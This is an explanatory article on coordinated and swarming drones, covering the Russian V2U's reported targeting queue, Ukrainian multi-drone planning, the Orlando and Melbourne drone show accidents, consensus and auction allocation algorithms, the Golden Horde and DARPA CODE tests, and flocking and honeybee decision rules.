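The V2U, a Russian attack drone, reportedly gets some of this flexibility without radio. According to The Straits Times, the colour of each drone's wings marks its place in the group's queue. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, it takes over the red drone's target.

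When a drone can take over a more important target that another has missed, the targets left standing are usually the less important ones, but the average number destroyed stays the same. With three drones, three targets and the same 80 per cent chance of a hit, the expected number is 2.4 either way. The chance of destroying the top target rises from 80 to 96 per cent if a second drone can step in, and to more than 99 per cent if a third can too. This assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely, and that every drone can tell a miss from a hit.

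The same article warns that a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up a place in the order and cause the drones behind it to move up too. It doesn't give the drones' actual rule, but a simple one would have this effect. Suppose red, orange, yellow, green and blue drones are heading for targets 1 to 5, and each works out its place from the drone in front. Yellow flies through smoke and loses sight of orange. If yellow's software treats orange as lost, yellow moves up to target 2, and green and blue then move up to targets 3 and 4. But orange is still flying, so two drones attack target 2 and none attacks target 5.

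Under a different rule, yellow could keep its own target whenever it loses sight of orange. Then, if the enemy really had shot orange down, nothing would attack target 2. Yellow's camera shows the same thing whether orange has been shot down or is only out of sight, so no rule based on the camera alone can be right every time. A short radio message from orange would resolve the uncertainty. Brimstone's reported order avoids the problem because no missile depends on seeing another, but it can't make up for the loss of a missile.

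The evidence for the V2U's queue is thin. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* summarises a May 2025 post by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, about seven drones that circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then reportedly dived at cars and people in its market. He wrote that one of the seven had colourful wing markings, which let the drones recognise each other. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds this reading consistent with the drones' behaviour but calls it "inferential" and impossible to confirm with certainty.

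Neither account mentions a queue, and a drone could recognise a neighbour as friendly without knowing its rank. *The Economist* names no source for the queue or for the takeover after a miss. The markings are probably real, and recognition plausibly explains them, but the claim about the queue remains unsupported. A published analysis of the software in captured drones would be much better evidence. CSIS also describes groups of six or seven drones that scatter when air defences hit one of them and then regroup. If they do work this way, the V2U is closer to swarming than to coordinated autonomy.

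Reports that the V2U flies without any link to an operator are better supported, because Ukrainian specialists have examined captured drones, but these reports apply only to some versions. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described a modem that let an operator fly the drone over a mobile phone network, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) ("Threat of the future") reports that by September, Beskrestnov had come across a third captured drone with no modem and concluded that the V2U no longer had any communication channel. CSIS reports the same for drones that Ukraine intercepted in October and November.

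Then, in February 2026, Beskrestnov said that V2Us were carrying Chinese mesh modems, as UNITED24 Media reported. Mesh modems can relay messages for one another, so the drones might be exchanging data among themselves, sending video to an operator, or both. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, still mentioned only the versions without a link when she wrote about the V2U in Salon in September 2026. The difference affects people on the ground because nobody can call back a drone that has no link, and jamming can't cut it off.

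### One program plans every route

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes a system that plans for the whole group. An operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies them by hand only in the final minutes of the mission.

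The ministry doesn't explain the calculation, but any planner of this kind has to meet the same condition. Let *x*ᵢ(*t*) be the planned position of drone *i* at time *t*, and let *d* be the smallest safe distance between two drones. Then for every pair of drones *i* and *j*, at every moment of the flight,

|*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)| ≥ *d*.

One common method is to plan the drones' routes one at a time. The program gives the first drone its best route, treats that drone as a moving obstacle when planning the second route, and continues through the group. This is fast, but the drones planned last may get long detours.

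Take-off times have to suit the operator as well as prevent collisions. If the operator needs three minutes to finish each delivery by hand and five drones arrive together, the last one has to circle for 12 minutes. If the drones take off three minutes apart and their flights are equally long, each one arrives just as the operator becomes free.

The ministry's claim that flying without GPS makes the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare is too strong. The ministry also credits "secure communications" with keeping them on course under jamming, and an enemy who disrupted those communications could presumably still interfere with the drones.

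The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, were among the first to use the system regularly for carrying supplies. The ministry credits the system with doubling the battalion's deliveries within a month. However, it doesn't say how many deliveries there were, how many drones and operators the battalion had before and after, how far the drones flew or how many were lost. Extra drones or better weather could have doubled the deliveries without any new software. The ministry also has a reason to publicise a successful unit, because it is trying to expand the technology. A comparison of deliveries per operator, and of losses, with a similar battalion that flew its drones one at a time in the same weeks would be better evidence of whether the system helped.

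*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a strike-drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, puts a whole bombing raid under one operator to save manpower. The saving could be considerable, since even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times. But the five bombers still need people to arm and repair them, so using one operator for all five doesn't cut the total staff to a fifth. The bombers could stay apart by following precomputed routes or by exchanging messages in flight, but we can't tell which from the ratio of operators to aircraft.

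Some of the group's targets, such as dug-in tanks, suit a fixed plan well because they are unlikely to move between the planning and the strike. Censor.NET's *Lasar’s Group drones destroyed three Russian tanks 65 km from front line* describes a raid on three tanks that Russian troops had dug in and covered. Neighbouring units had found the tanks, and Lasar's Group planned the mission once it had confirmed the coordinates. The group claims to have destroyed all three in a single sortie. The report doesn't give the number of operators, so the raid isn't evidence for the one-to-five ratio.

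### When every drone follows the wrong plan

Drone light shows are a civilian form of coordinated autonomy, and accident investigators have examined some of their failures in detail. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a show of about 500 drones, each weighing roughly a kilogram, over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Several drones collided and fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, injuring him so badly that he needed open-heart surgery.

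The US National Transportation Safety Board set out the sequence in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. About five drones did not accept their launch data at first, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and restarted the whole fleet. The crew then removed two drones that still showed faults. All the others showed green, but nobody had sent them the file with their final flight paths. At take-off, the drones did not rise in even layers as they should have, and they collided as they moved into position for the first picture.

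The show was also in the wrong place. The preliminary report described a rotation of 7 degrees. At that angle, a drone 100 metres from the pivot would be about 12 metres out of position. The final report, from September 2026, found that the flight area was misaligned by 59 feet (18 metres), according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reported that someone had entered an incorrect centre point in the show software.

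The drones could not have detected this kind of error by checking their distances from each other. If software shifts or rotates every path by the same amount, those distances stay the same, so the plan still passes the collision test even if it now takes the whole group over the audience. Detecting the error requires comparing the plan with something outside it, such as the measured position of the shoreline or the crowd.

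A geofence, a virtual boundary that drones are not supposed to cross, should have provided this protection, but the preliminary report found that the misalignment had put the fence too close to the audience as well. The fence was also set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. FOX 35 Orlando reported that the pilot had not updated the fence before take-off. A safeguard gives little protection against a mistake if it depends on the same mistaken data. The drone that hit the boy reached 66 mph (106 km/h) before it crossed the fence and was still travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when it struck him.

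The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the show continue. He judged this safest, given the steps needed to pause the show and recover the aircraft, and the paths the other drones were flying. This is plausible, since a drone that stops can end up in the path of one still moving. The remaining drones, about 450, finished the show and landed without further incident. The pilot told investigators that another five or ten minutes with his checklist might have made the difference. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots at every show, independent checks of the settings, and larger safety zones.

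Another show had failed in July 2023 because of the weather. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (July 2025) describes how 500 drones in Melbourne met stronger winds shortly after take-off than they could handle. Many were soon out of position, but the group automatically moved on to the show area over the water, where the errors multiplied and drones collided. Unlike the pilot in Orlando, this one told the drones to hold position and tried to bring the worst affected back individually. The control computer then lost contact with almost 400 of them, and 427 were lost in total. The wind speed had been on the pilot's screen, but the pilot didn't know that the software displayed it, and the software had no alarm for excessive wind.

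### What planning beforehand makes easier

Despite these accidents, coordinated autonomy has practical advantages. A commander can know before take-off where every machine should be at each moment, and can warn other aircraft to stay away. The group also needs little bandwidth, because the planner can send the routes before launch and the drones may then need only occasional corrections, or none.

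A fixed plan is also simpler to test. A show of 500 drones contains 124,750 possible pairs, and a computer can check the planned distance between each pair throughout the flight before takeoff. If the drones can change their plan in the air, testers have to consider every plan the drones might adopt. However, the check on a fixed plan is reliable only if its assumptions hold. In the valley, drones flying at 15 metres per second and two minutes apart have 1,800 metres between them. If a weak motor slows A to 10 metres per second, B will catch up in six minutes.

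The planner can prepare for this with a wider gap, or with an instruction such as "if you are more than 30 seconds late, climb to 500 metres". A sensor that detects nearby aircraft could also make B slow down. But these measures handle only problems that somebody foresaw, and none redivides the work between the drones. If B was sent to area 2 only because of a convoy, and the convoy drives away, B will still arrive on time and photograph an empty road. To follow the convoy, the group needs either a planner who learns of the change and can still contact the drones, or drones that can redivide the work themselves.

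## How do collaborating machines agree on who does what?

Suppose the convoy leaves area 2 while drones A, B and C are in the air and out of contact with their planner. To redivide the work, the drones have to agree on a fact, such as where the convoy is now, and on a plan, such as which drone follows it. Engineers use "consensus" for both, meaning a procedure in which members exchange messages until they all hold the same value or plan. The methods differ because drones can average their estimates of a position but can't average their plans. If one drone proposes sending C to area 1 and another proposes area 3, the average would send C to area 2, which neither proposed.

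### Agreeing on facts

Each drone has glimpsed the convoy and estimated how far it has driven along a road. A's estimate is 10 km, B's is 12 km and C's is 17 km. If their errors are independent and about equally large, the average, 13 km, is a sensible combined estimate. Each drone could compute it at once if it received the other two estimates. But suppose A and C are too far apart to communicate directly, so each can exchange messages only with B.

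Average consensus gets round this by repetition. In every round, each drone sends its current number to its neighbours, meaning the drones it can reach directly. It then moves its own number part of the way towards theirs:

*x*ᵢ ← *x*ᵢ + ε Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

The sum covers drone *i*'s neighbours *j*, and ε is the step size. With ε = 0.4, the three estimates become 10.8, 13.2 and 15 km after one round, and about 11.8, 13.0 and 14.3 km after two. The average stays at 13 km because each link adds to one drone's estimate the same amount it subtracts from the other's. All three estimates approach 13 km, although A and C never communicate directly.

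*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) gives two conditions for this to work. A chain of links must lead from every drone to every other, and ε must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has. If ε were 1, two drones with the numbers 10 and 20 would swap numbers forever, because each would move all the way to the other's number. For the group to agree on the plain average, the links must also work equally in both directions. If some drones can hear others that can't hear them, the group can still agree, but usually on a weighted average that gives more influence to drones that many others hear.

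How fast the drones agree depends on the shape of the network. With a suitable ε, each round reduces the disagreement to at most 1 − ελ₂ times its previous size, where λ₂ is the network's algebraic connectivity. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that has each drone's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 for each link. If the drones hold numbers that aren't all equal, the sum of the squared differences across the links can be divided by the sum of the squared differences from the average. λ₂ is also the smallest value this ratio can take over all such sets of numbers.

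For ten drones in a line, λ₂ is about 0.098. It is so small because the drones' numbers can rise gradually from one end of the line to the other. Each drone's number is then close to its neighbours' and changes only slightly each round, even though the numbers at the two ends are far apart. With ε = 0.4, each round removes about 4 per cent of such a disagreement, so reducing it to a hundredth of its original size takes about 115 rounds. If every drone is linked to every other, λ₂ is 10. With ε = 0.1, the fraction of the disagreement left after one round is then 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, because each drone has received all nine other numbers.

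The full network needs 45 links and the line only nine, but a few well-placed links can make a large difference. Joining the two ends of the line to make a ring takes one more link and raises λ₂ to about 0.38, nearly four times the line's value. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give the example of a network of 1,000 members with ten links each, all to near neighbours. Rewiring some of those links at random, so that they reach distant members, can make λ₂ more than 1,500 times as large. This suggests that one aircraft high enough to relay between distant drones may speed up agreement more than many extra links between nearby ones.

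If the network splits in two, λ₂ falls to zero and each part settles on its own average. A single drone that never changes its number, because it is faulty or an enemy controls it, pulls all the others towards that number.

With a small change, the same update can keep the drones in formation. If B's place is 500 metres to the right of A, the software subtracts that distance before comparing their positions. The drones then agree on where the formation is, and each keeps its place in it.

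### Same facts, same plan?

Once the drones agree on the facts, they still have to divide the areas, one each. Suppose each drone gives every area a score, such as the value of the photograph minus the fuel needed to get it. The group's objective is to maximize the sum of the three drones' scores for their assigned areas.

| Drone | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 3 |
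| C | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The three drones could each hold the whole table and work out the best plan separately. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes designs of this type, in which every machine carries its own copy of a central planner. The machines use consensus to align their data before they plan. If the tables match and the planners break ties in the same way, the drones arrive at the same plan without negotiating.

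If the tables differ, the plans can clash. The best plan for the table above sends A to area 2, B to area 3 and C to area 1. Suppose one of the nine scores in C's copy is wrong, giving A a 4 for area 2 instead of an 8. The best plan for C's table then sends A to area 1, B to area 3 and C to area 2. As a result, A and C both fly to area 2 and no drone photographs area 1, even though each drone chose the best plan for its own table.

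### An auction without an auctioneer

An auction avoids the clash by making the drones agree directly on the winners. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the two best-known algorithms. The consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA) gives each drone one task, and the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) can give each drone several.

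Neither algorithm has an auctioneer. Each drone keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for every area and the drone that made it. In CBAA, the drones then repeat these steps:

1. A drone without an area looks at the areas where its own score beats the highest bid on its list, and bids on the one where it scores most.
2. It sends the change in its list to its neighbours.
3. A drone that receives a higher bid than the one on its list replaces the entry and can pass the news on.
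4. A drone that finds it has been outbid gives up the area and goes back to step 1.

In the first round, all three drones bid on area 1. A bids 9, B bids 8 and C bids 7. They exchange bids, and B and C yield because A's bid is highest. In the second round, B and C both bid on area 2. B bids 4 and C bids 3, so C yields again. In the third round, C bids 1 on area 3, and nobody competes. A takes area 1, B takes area 2 and C takes area 3, for a total score of 14.

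A working version needs a few more rules. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), a benchmark of such algorithms, uses a fixed rule to break ties, because otherwise two drones with equal bids might both keep the same area. A robot in the benchmark can also forward another robot's bid, so A's bid can reach C through B. A robot that gives up a target sends a release message, but this can't erase a stronger bid that another robot has made in the meantime.

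These rules let the auction work even when the drones disagree about some facts. C's mistaken belief about A's score does no harm, because A bids for itself. If C misjudges its own score, it may get the wrong area, but two drones won't keep the same area once their lists match. Choi and colleagues show that their algorithms still produce conflict-free assignments when vehicles have inconsistent information about the situation and when the communication network varies.

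### How far from the best plan?

The auction's plan is only the fourth best of the six ways to give three drones one area each. The best plan sends A to area 2, B to area 3 and C to area 1, and scores 8 + 3 + 7 = 18. Compared with the auction's plan, A and B each lose 1 point, but C gains 6. This plan can't be found from the bids alone, because A's bid of 9 and C's bid of 7 don't include the fact that A has an almost equally good alternative while C has only poor ones.

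*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) summarises a proof that, under certain conditions, CBBA's total score is at least 50 per cent of the best possible. In the example, this guarantees at least 9 points, and the auction scores 14.

The one-area case shows where the 50 per cent comes from. The auction gives the same result as repeatedly choosing the highest remaining score in the table and crossing out that drone and area. Each choice rules out at most two assignments in the best plan, one for that drone and one for that area. Neither can score higher than the auction's choice, because that choice was the highest score left. The auction's plan therefore scores at least half as much as the best plan.

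The result can come very close to that limit. Suppose A scores 100 for area 1 and 99 for area 2, while B scores 99 for area 1 and nothing for area 2. The auction sends A to area 1 and B to area 2, for a total of 100. Swapping them would give 198.

When drones can take several tasks, the guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that adding an area to a longer list must never be worth more than adding it to a shorter one. Scores must not be negative, and the network must stay connected long enough for the drones to finish.

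The assumption of diminishing returns can fail in ordinary missions. Suppose two areas lie side by side, far from the drone. Each photograph is worth 5 points, flying to one area uses fuel worth 6 points, and visiting both uses fuel worth 7. Photographing both areas would gain the drone 3 points, but photographing only one would lose it a point, so a drone that considers one area at a time will bid on neither. The guarantee also covers only the sum of the scores, so the drones may still finish slowly or fail to photograph the most important area.

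### What a central planner would do better

A central planner with the whole table could find the 18-point plan. The standard method for assigning one task to each machine is the Hungarian algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost. The planner can use it here by treating low scores as high costs.

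The planner may need no more messages than the auction. If it is in the crewed aircraft and in direct contact with all three drones, it takes six messages, three reports in and three orders out. The auction also takes six if the drones are all in range of each other and send only new bids. They send three in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. The reports are somewhat longer than the bids because each contains three scores.

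The auction also has little or no advantage when ten drones in a line divide ten areas. If the drone at one end is the planner, reports from the other nine cross 45 links in total and the orders cross the same 45 on the way back, making 90 transmissions. In an auction, sending each winning bid along the whole line takes eight or nine transmissions. Ten areas therefore need at least 80 to 90 transmissions if each transmission carries a single bid, and more whenever a later bid beats an earlier one. The auction can also be slower. A bid may need nine rounds to reach the far end, so the auction may take up to 90 rounds if the areas are settled one after another.

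So an auction doesn't necessarily reduce radio traffic. Its main advantage is still that the group doesn't depend on a central planner, which could be lost. In the example, A, B and C give up 4 points for this advantage.

The central planner's advantage in quality also shrinks as the problem gets harder. When each drone takes several tasks and their order matters, the problem is NP-hard, as *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) notes. No known method always finds the best plan quickly as such a problem grows, so a central planner may have to use an approximate plan too.

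### Bundles and newer methods

In CBBA, each drone bids on several tasks by building a bundle, an ordered list of the tasks it is bidding for. The drone adds whichever task raises its total score most, given the tasks already on its list, and bids the amount of the increase. The drones then exchange bids as before.

A drone that loses one task has to reconsider the tasks that follow it. Suppose drone A plans to photograph area 1 and then area 2. It would reach area 2 late, so it bids only 5 for that area. If another drone wins area 1, A can fly straight to area 2, which is now worth 8 to it. A therefore drops both areas from its bundle and bids again on area 2. In the asynchronous version in the 2026 benchmark, the robots also attach a time to each bid because messages may arrive out of order.

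Much recent work addresses particular weaknesses of CBBA. The event-driven version sends messages only after certain events instead of continually, and *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* cites a 52 per cent reduction in communication with equally good allocations. That paper's own method lets robots bid on groups of tasks. In the example of the two distant areas, a drone could then bid 3 for the pair instead of rejecting each area separately.

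*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies tasks that appear or change during a mission as a main difficulty for CBBA. It also describes a 2025 variant by Dong, Liu and Mai that first divides a large group into geographical clusters, so each has a smaller problem to solve. This should save time, but a drone near the edge of one cluster may be the best choice for a task just inside the next.

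Tasks that need two drones at once, such as photographing opposite sides of a building at the same moment, are another difficulty because CBBA chooses only one winner for each task. The 2025 survey describes a grouping algorithm that extends CBBA to tasks for several machines. The comparison method in *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation* instead divides a joint task into separate slots, each of which needs one capability. Filling the slots doesn't ensure that the drones arrive together.

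Time can also run out before the machines agree. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses a modified CBBA to share out observations among satellites. The original CBBA continues until no new messages have arrived for a set number of rounds. The paper changes this rule because the satellites could not have finished computing before they needed the schedule. Their scores also didn't always have diminishing returns, so the method adjusts, or "warps", the bids to keep the properties that consensus needs. These practical compromises suggest that a proof about CBBA may not cover every system that claims to use it.

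Learned allocation replaces some of the hand-written scoring with a neural network, often one trained by reinforcement learning. *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2025), a survey, notes that a trained network needs little computing to run. Most of the computing is done in training, before launch, which suits a small drone with a modest computer. The survey also describes decentralised versions as more robust to failed robots and unstable communications than centralised ones.

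A network that has learned to choose good tasks may still send two drones to the same one. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) reports that learned methods often struggle to guarantee conflict-free assignments or to converge consistently, and sometimes succeed less often than auctions. The paper proposes its own method, so its criticism of others may not be impartial, but the concern is reasonable. An auction's rules determine what happens when two drones bid for the same area, while a learned policy may only make the clash unlikely.

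A hybrid of learned and auction-based allocation can keep some benefits of both. In one version of CBBA, a neural network helps each robot build its bundle, and the robots still exchange bids to settle conflicts. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* reports that this shortened the average distance travelled as the number of tasks grew. CBBA's 50 per cent guarantee would apply only if the learned scores also had diminishing returns, which training doesn't ensure. Older methods still serve as baselines for new learned allocators, including CBBA and the Hungarian algorithm in the 2026 reinforcement-learning paper.

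### Golden Horde: bombs that divided their targets

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested collaborative weapons in its Golden Horde programme. The weapons were modified Small Diameter Bombs with radios, a processor for the collaboration software and a seeker that could detect GPS jammers. AFRL (2021) describes the first flight test, on 15 December 2020, when an F-16 released two of them. The bombs made contact with each other and detected a jammer. Under rules loaded before the flight, two other targets had higher priority than the jammer, so the bombs worked together to identify those two.

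They then hit neither. Someone had loaded the wrong software, so the collaboration system's commands never reached the navigation system, and the bombs struck a fail-safe location instead. Fail-safe behaviour is what a machine is set to do when it loses instructions or detects a fault. Inside Defense reported that the laboratory was fixing its software processes before the next flight. (It also described the new targets as GPS jammers, which is hard to reconcile with AFRL's account.)

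The test is useful because it separates agreeing on a plan from carrying it out. More simulated auctions would not have revealed the fault if the simulation left out the connection to the navigation system. Before the second flight, the team checked the new software in simulations that included the weapon's hardware.

According to AFRL, four bombs flown on 19 February 2021 identified a "pop-up" target, assigned themselves to several targets and timed their strikes to match. On the third and last flight, on 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. AFRL (2021) says that a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target while they were in flight. Two bombs made a synchronised attack on one target, and two others synchronised their attacks on separate targets. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reports that the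 weapons hit every planned target.

The bombs had limited autonomy. According to AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum*, they could attack only targets or groups of targets that a person had selected during mission planning. Their rules of engagement listed acceptable actions and what to do if none was available. The group could choose between "plays", prepared behaviours that became available or unavailable under set conditions, much as American football players switch to another play they have practised.

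The bombs could therefore decide which approved targets to attack, which bomb would attack each one, and which approved play to use. They couldn't add a new kind of target or invent a play. The pop-up target in the second test presumably fell within an approved group. By the definitions used here, this is collaborative autonomy. In the third test, a person could also change the plan during the flight by sending a message from the ground station.

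Three flights with 12 bombs show that the weapons could communicate, choose and synchronise in a prepared test. AFRL doesn't say in its accounts which allocation algorithm the bombs used, how close their choices came to the best possible plan, or how the results compare with those of 12 ordinary bombs sent to fixed targets. Ordinary bombs might have done as well if the planned targets had stayed where they were. The second and third flights, in which targets appeared or changed, are therefore more relevant than the number of hits.

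Golden Horde did not lead directly to a new weapon. After the first test, AFRL said it did not intend to put the technology into service on this bomb. It later cancelled plans to fly collaborative decoys, alone and with the bombs. The programme moved to the Colosseum, a test environment where companies could try their software on virtual copies of weapons, on real weapon hardware connected to a simulation, and on small drones standing in for weapons. AFRL expected this to make it cheaper for new companies to take part and to speed up turning an algorithm into a weapon.

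### CODE: one commander and a group of drones

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, had already tested similar ideas on reusable drones. Its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme aimed to give existing aircraft software that would let them share data, negotiate assignments and coordinate their actions under one human mission commander. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) reports that the two main contractors' teams had selected about 20 autonomous behaviours. A group could recruit other CODE aircraft nearby if it lost members or met an unexpected threat.

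In DARPA's example of a command, the commander would circle several drones on a screen and say "This is Group 1", then circle part of the map and say "Group 1 search this area." The software would divide the search among those drones and give their former tasks to the rest of the team. Depending on rules set in advance, it would either start the new plan immediately or wait for the commander to approve it. The interface research also looked at how to show the plan's effects on other parts of the mission.

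In the photography mission, a pilot could use the same method to send B and C after the convoy, and the software would leave A with the remaining areas. The pilot would choose which drones were in the group and what the group should do, but not each drone's route. This combines teamed autonomy between the pilot and the group with collaborative autonomy among the drones.

After simulations in the first phase, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon led teams that flew modified Tigershark drones at China Lake in California. GovConWire's *Video Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment CODE Phase 2 Flight Tests* reports that both teams flew two real aircraft with four virtual ones. The drones navigated without GPS, changed formation and adapted to losses. In January 2018, DARPA announced in *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* that Raytheon would complete the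 software.

Larger tests followed at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Over three weeks in 2018, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft searched for and engaged targets behind simulated air defences. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft began under a commander's supervision. When communications weakened or stopped, they kept to the intent of the mission plan without live human direction. Some targets appeared only after the mission had begun, and the aircraft had no GPS for extended periods.

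In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew four runs with up to 14 virtual aircraft. According to DARPA (2019), earlier drones went back to their last programmed mission if they lost contact with their operators, whereas the CODE aircraft could share information and adapt to targets and threats as they appeared. DARPA handed the software over to Naval Air Systems Command, which had set up a laboratory to make it available to other services.

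"Communications were offline" could mean that the drones had lost contact only with their commander or also with each other, and they can hold an auction only if they can still contact each other. DARPA describes them as collaborating "with minimal communication", so some of them presumably still had links to each other. Its accounts leave out how much data these links carried, how often messages were lost and how long the drones took to agree on a new plan.

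The tests also mixed real and virtual aircraft. Tests with virtual aircraft can show whether the software can divide work among 30 members, but not whether 30 real radios would work together near a jammer. DARPA gives no success rate for the four final runs and no comparison with drones that had a fixed plan. The tests are good evidence that six real aircraft could work as a group without constant direction, but weaker evidence of how well a larger group would do in combat.

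The Tigersharks' low speed is another reason for caution. DARPA says they had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft it planned to use. If a group needs six seconds to agree, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 180 metres in that time. At 300 metres per second, it covers 1.8 km, and the scores it used for its bids may be out of date.

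## How does a swarm act without a leader or a plan?

Members of a swarm react only to their neighbours. The group's behaviour emerges from these reactions and isn't written into any member's program, much as a traffic jam forms without any driver intending it. Because the swarm has no plan, its members don't lose time agreeing on one.

### Three rules for a flock

The best-known example comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to show a flock of birds without scripting every bird's path by hand. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules. An online textbook from Ohio State University uses the names that later became common. In order of priority, the rules are:

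1. Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
2. Alignment: match the neighbours' speed and direction.
3. Cohesion: steer towards the neighbours' average position.

A boid's neighbours are the boids within a set radius, and nearer ones have more influence. Alignment prevents many collisions before separation is needed, because two boids with the same speed and direction stay the same distance apart. Cohesion mostly affects boids at the edge of the flock. A boid in the middle has neighbours all round it, so it is already close to their average position, while a boid at the edge has all its neighbours on one side and turns inwards.

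The rules can conflict. At first Reynolds took a weighted average of the three, which worked in open air but failed near obstacles. Among skyscrapers, flying north along one street or east along another might be safe, but the average of the two leads into a building. He therefore limited each boid's total acceleration and allocated it to the rules in order of priority. For example, if the limit is 1 unit and separation needs 0.7 and alignment 0.5, separation gets its full 0.7, alignment gets the remaining 0.3, and cohesion gets nothing until the danger has passed.

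Boids released at random near each other soon gather and head the same way. When they meet an obstacle, the flock can split, because a boid that still has neighbours doesn't react to the rest of the flock turning away. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, so the members of a scattered flock all rushed there at once. The flocking therefore looked natural only when each boid had a limited view.

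Reynolds admits that the success of his simulations is hard to measure objectively. Viewers recognised the result as a flock, which shows that three rules can produce flock-like motion. That is enough for an engineer, although it doesn't show that birds follow those rules.

### Where the goal is

Reynolds called the result "happy aimless flocking". To get a flock across the screen, he had to add a target point that every boid steered towards and then move that point along the route he wanted.

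A swarm can also pursue a goal that none of its members stores. A designer who wants a whole district photographed can give three hundred drones only the earlier rule of moving towards ground that no neighbour is covering. Leaving out the goal saves memory and messages, but no drone can detect when the whole district has been photographed. Unless the designer adds another rule, such as "fly home after 40 minutes", the drones will go on spreading out over ground they have already photographed.

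The designer also has to work backwards from the desired behaviour to the rules that would produce it. *Swarm Robotics*, a UNIDIR study (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), reports that there seems to be no general method for this. Even Reynolds, who controlled every detail of his simulated world, spent a lot of time trying to get "uncooperative flocks to move as intended". Evolution produced the rules that animals follow. *Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) points out that people have to design robot swarms, and want them for a specific task.

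### A few members that know the way

A target point that every drone receives still needs a message to every drone. Couzin, Krause and colleagues, in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), found that a moving group can manage with far less. In their simulation, each animal first turns away from any neighbour that is too close. If none is, it moves towards its neighbours and aligns with them. A few informed animals also have a preferred direction, for example towards food. They steer along

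**d** + ω**g**,

where **d** is the direction their neighbours' influence gives them, **g** is the direction they prefer (both arrows of length 1), and ω is the weight of the preference. If the neighbours are heading north and an informed animal wants to go east with ω = 0.5, it flies about 27 degrees east of north. Its neighbours then turn slightly to align with it, their neighbours turn too, and the change spreads. The animals send no signals, and none of them knows which others are informed.

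Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to travel with a given accuracy. In a group of 50 with five informed members, increasing the weight ω made the group more accurate but also more likely to break up, because the informed members left the others behind.

Couzin and colleagues then gave informed members different preferences. In groups of 100, five animals preferred one direction and five preferred another. The group travelled in the average direction if the two were close together, and in one of the two at random if they were far apart. When six animals preferred one direction and five the other, and the directions were far enough apart, the group went with the majority, although no animal had counted how many preferred each direction.

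Averaging is dangerous if the two directions lead to valleys on either side of a mountain. An added rule reduced this problem by having informed animals give their preferred direction more weight when they were travelling within 20 degrees of it, and less when they were not. Groups with this rule chose one direction even when the two were fairly close together. When the two subgroups were equal in size, the whole group tended to follow the one with more accurate information.

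An operator could use the same effect by sending the convoy's new position to ten drones in a hundred and letting the others follow. But a majority of the informed members can be wrong together. The paper suggests a design for robots but does not test it, and its simulated animals all follow the same social rules.

### Fifteen bees at the entrance

A honeybee swarm of up to 10,000 must pick one new nest site and arrive there together. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006) describe in American Scientist how a few hundred scouts choose the site for the rest. A scout that finds a good cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate where the site is. She repeats the dance circuit more times for a better site, and may do so a hundred times or more on her first return from an excellent one, so better sites attract more visitors. The swarm can therefore choose between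 two sites even if no scout has compared them.

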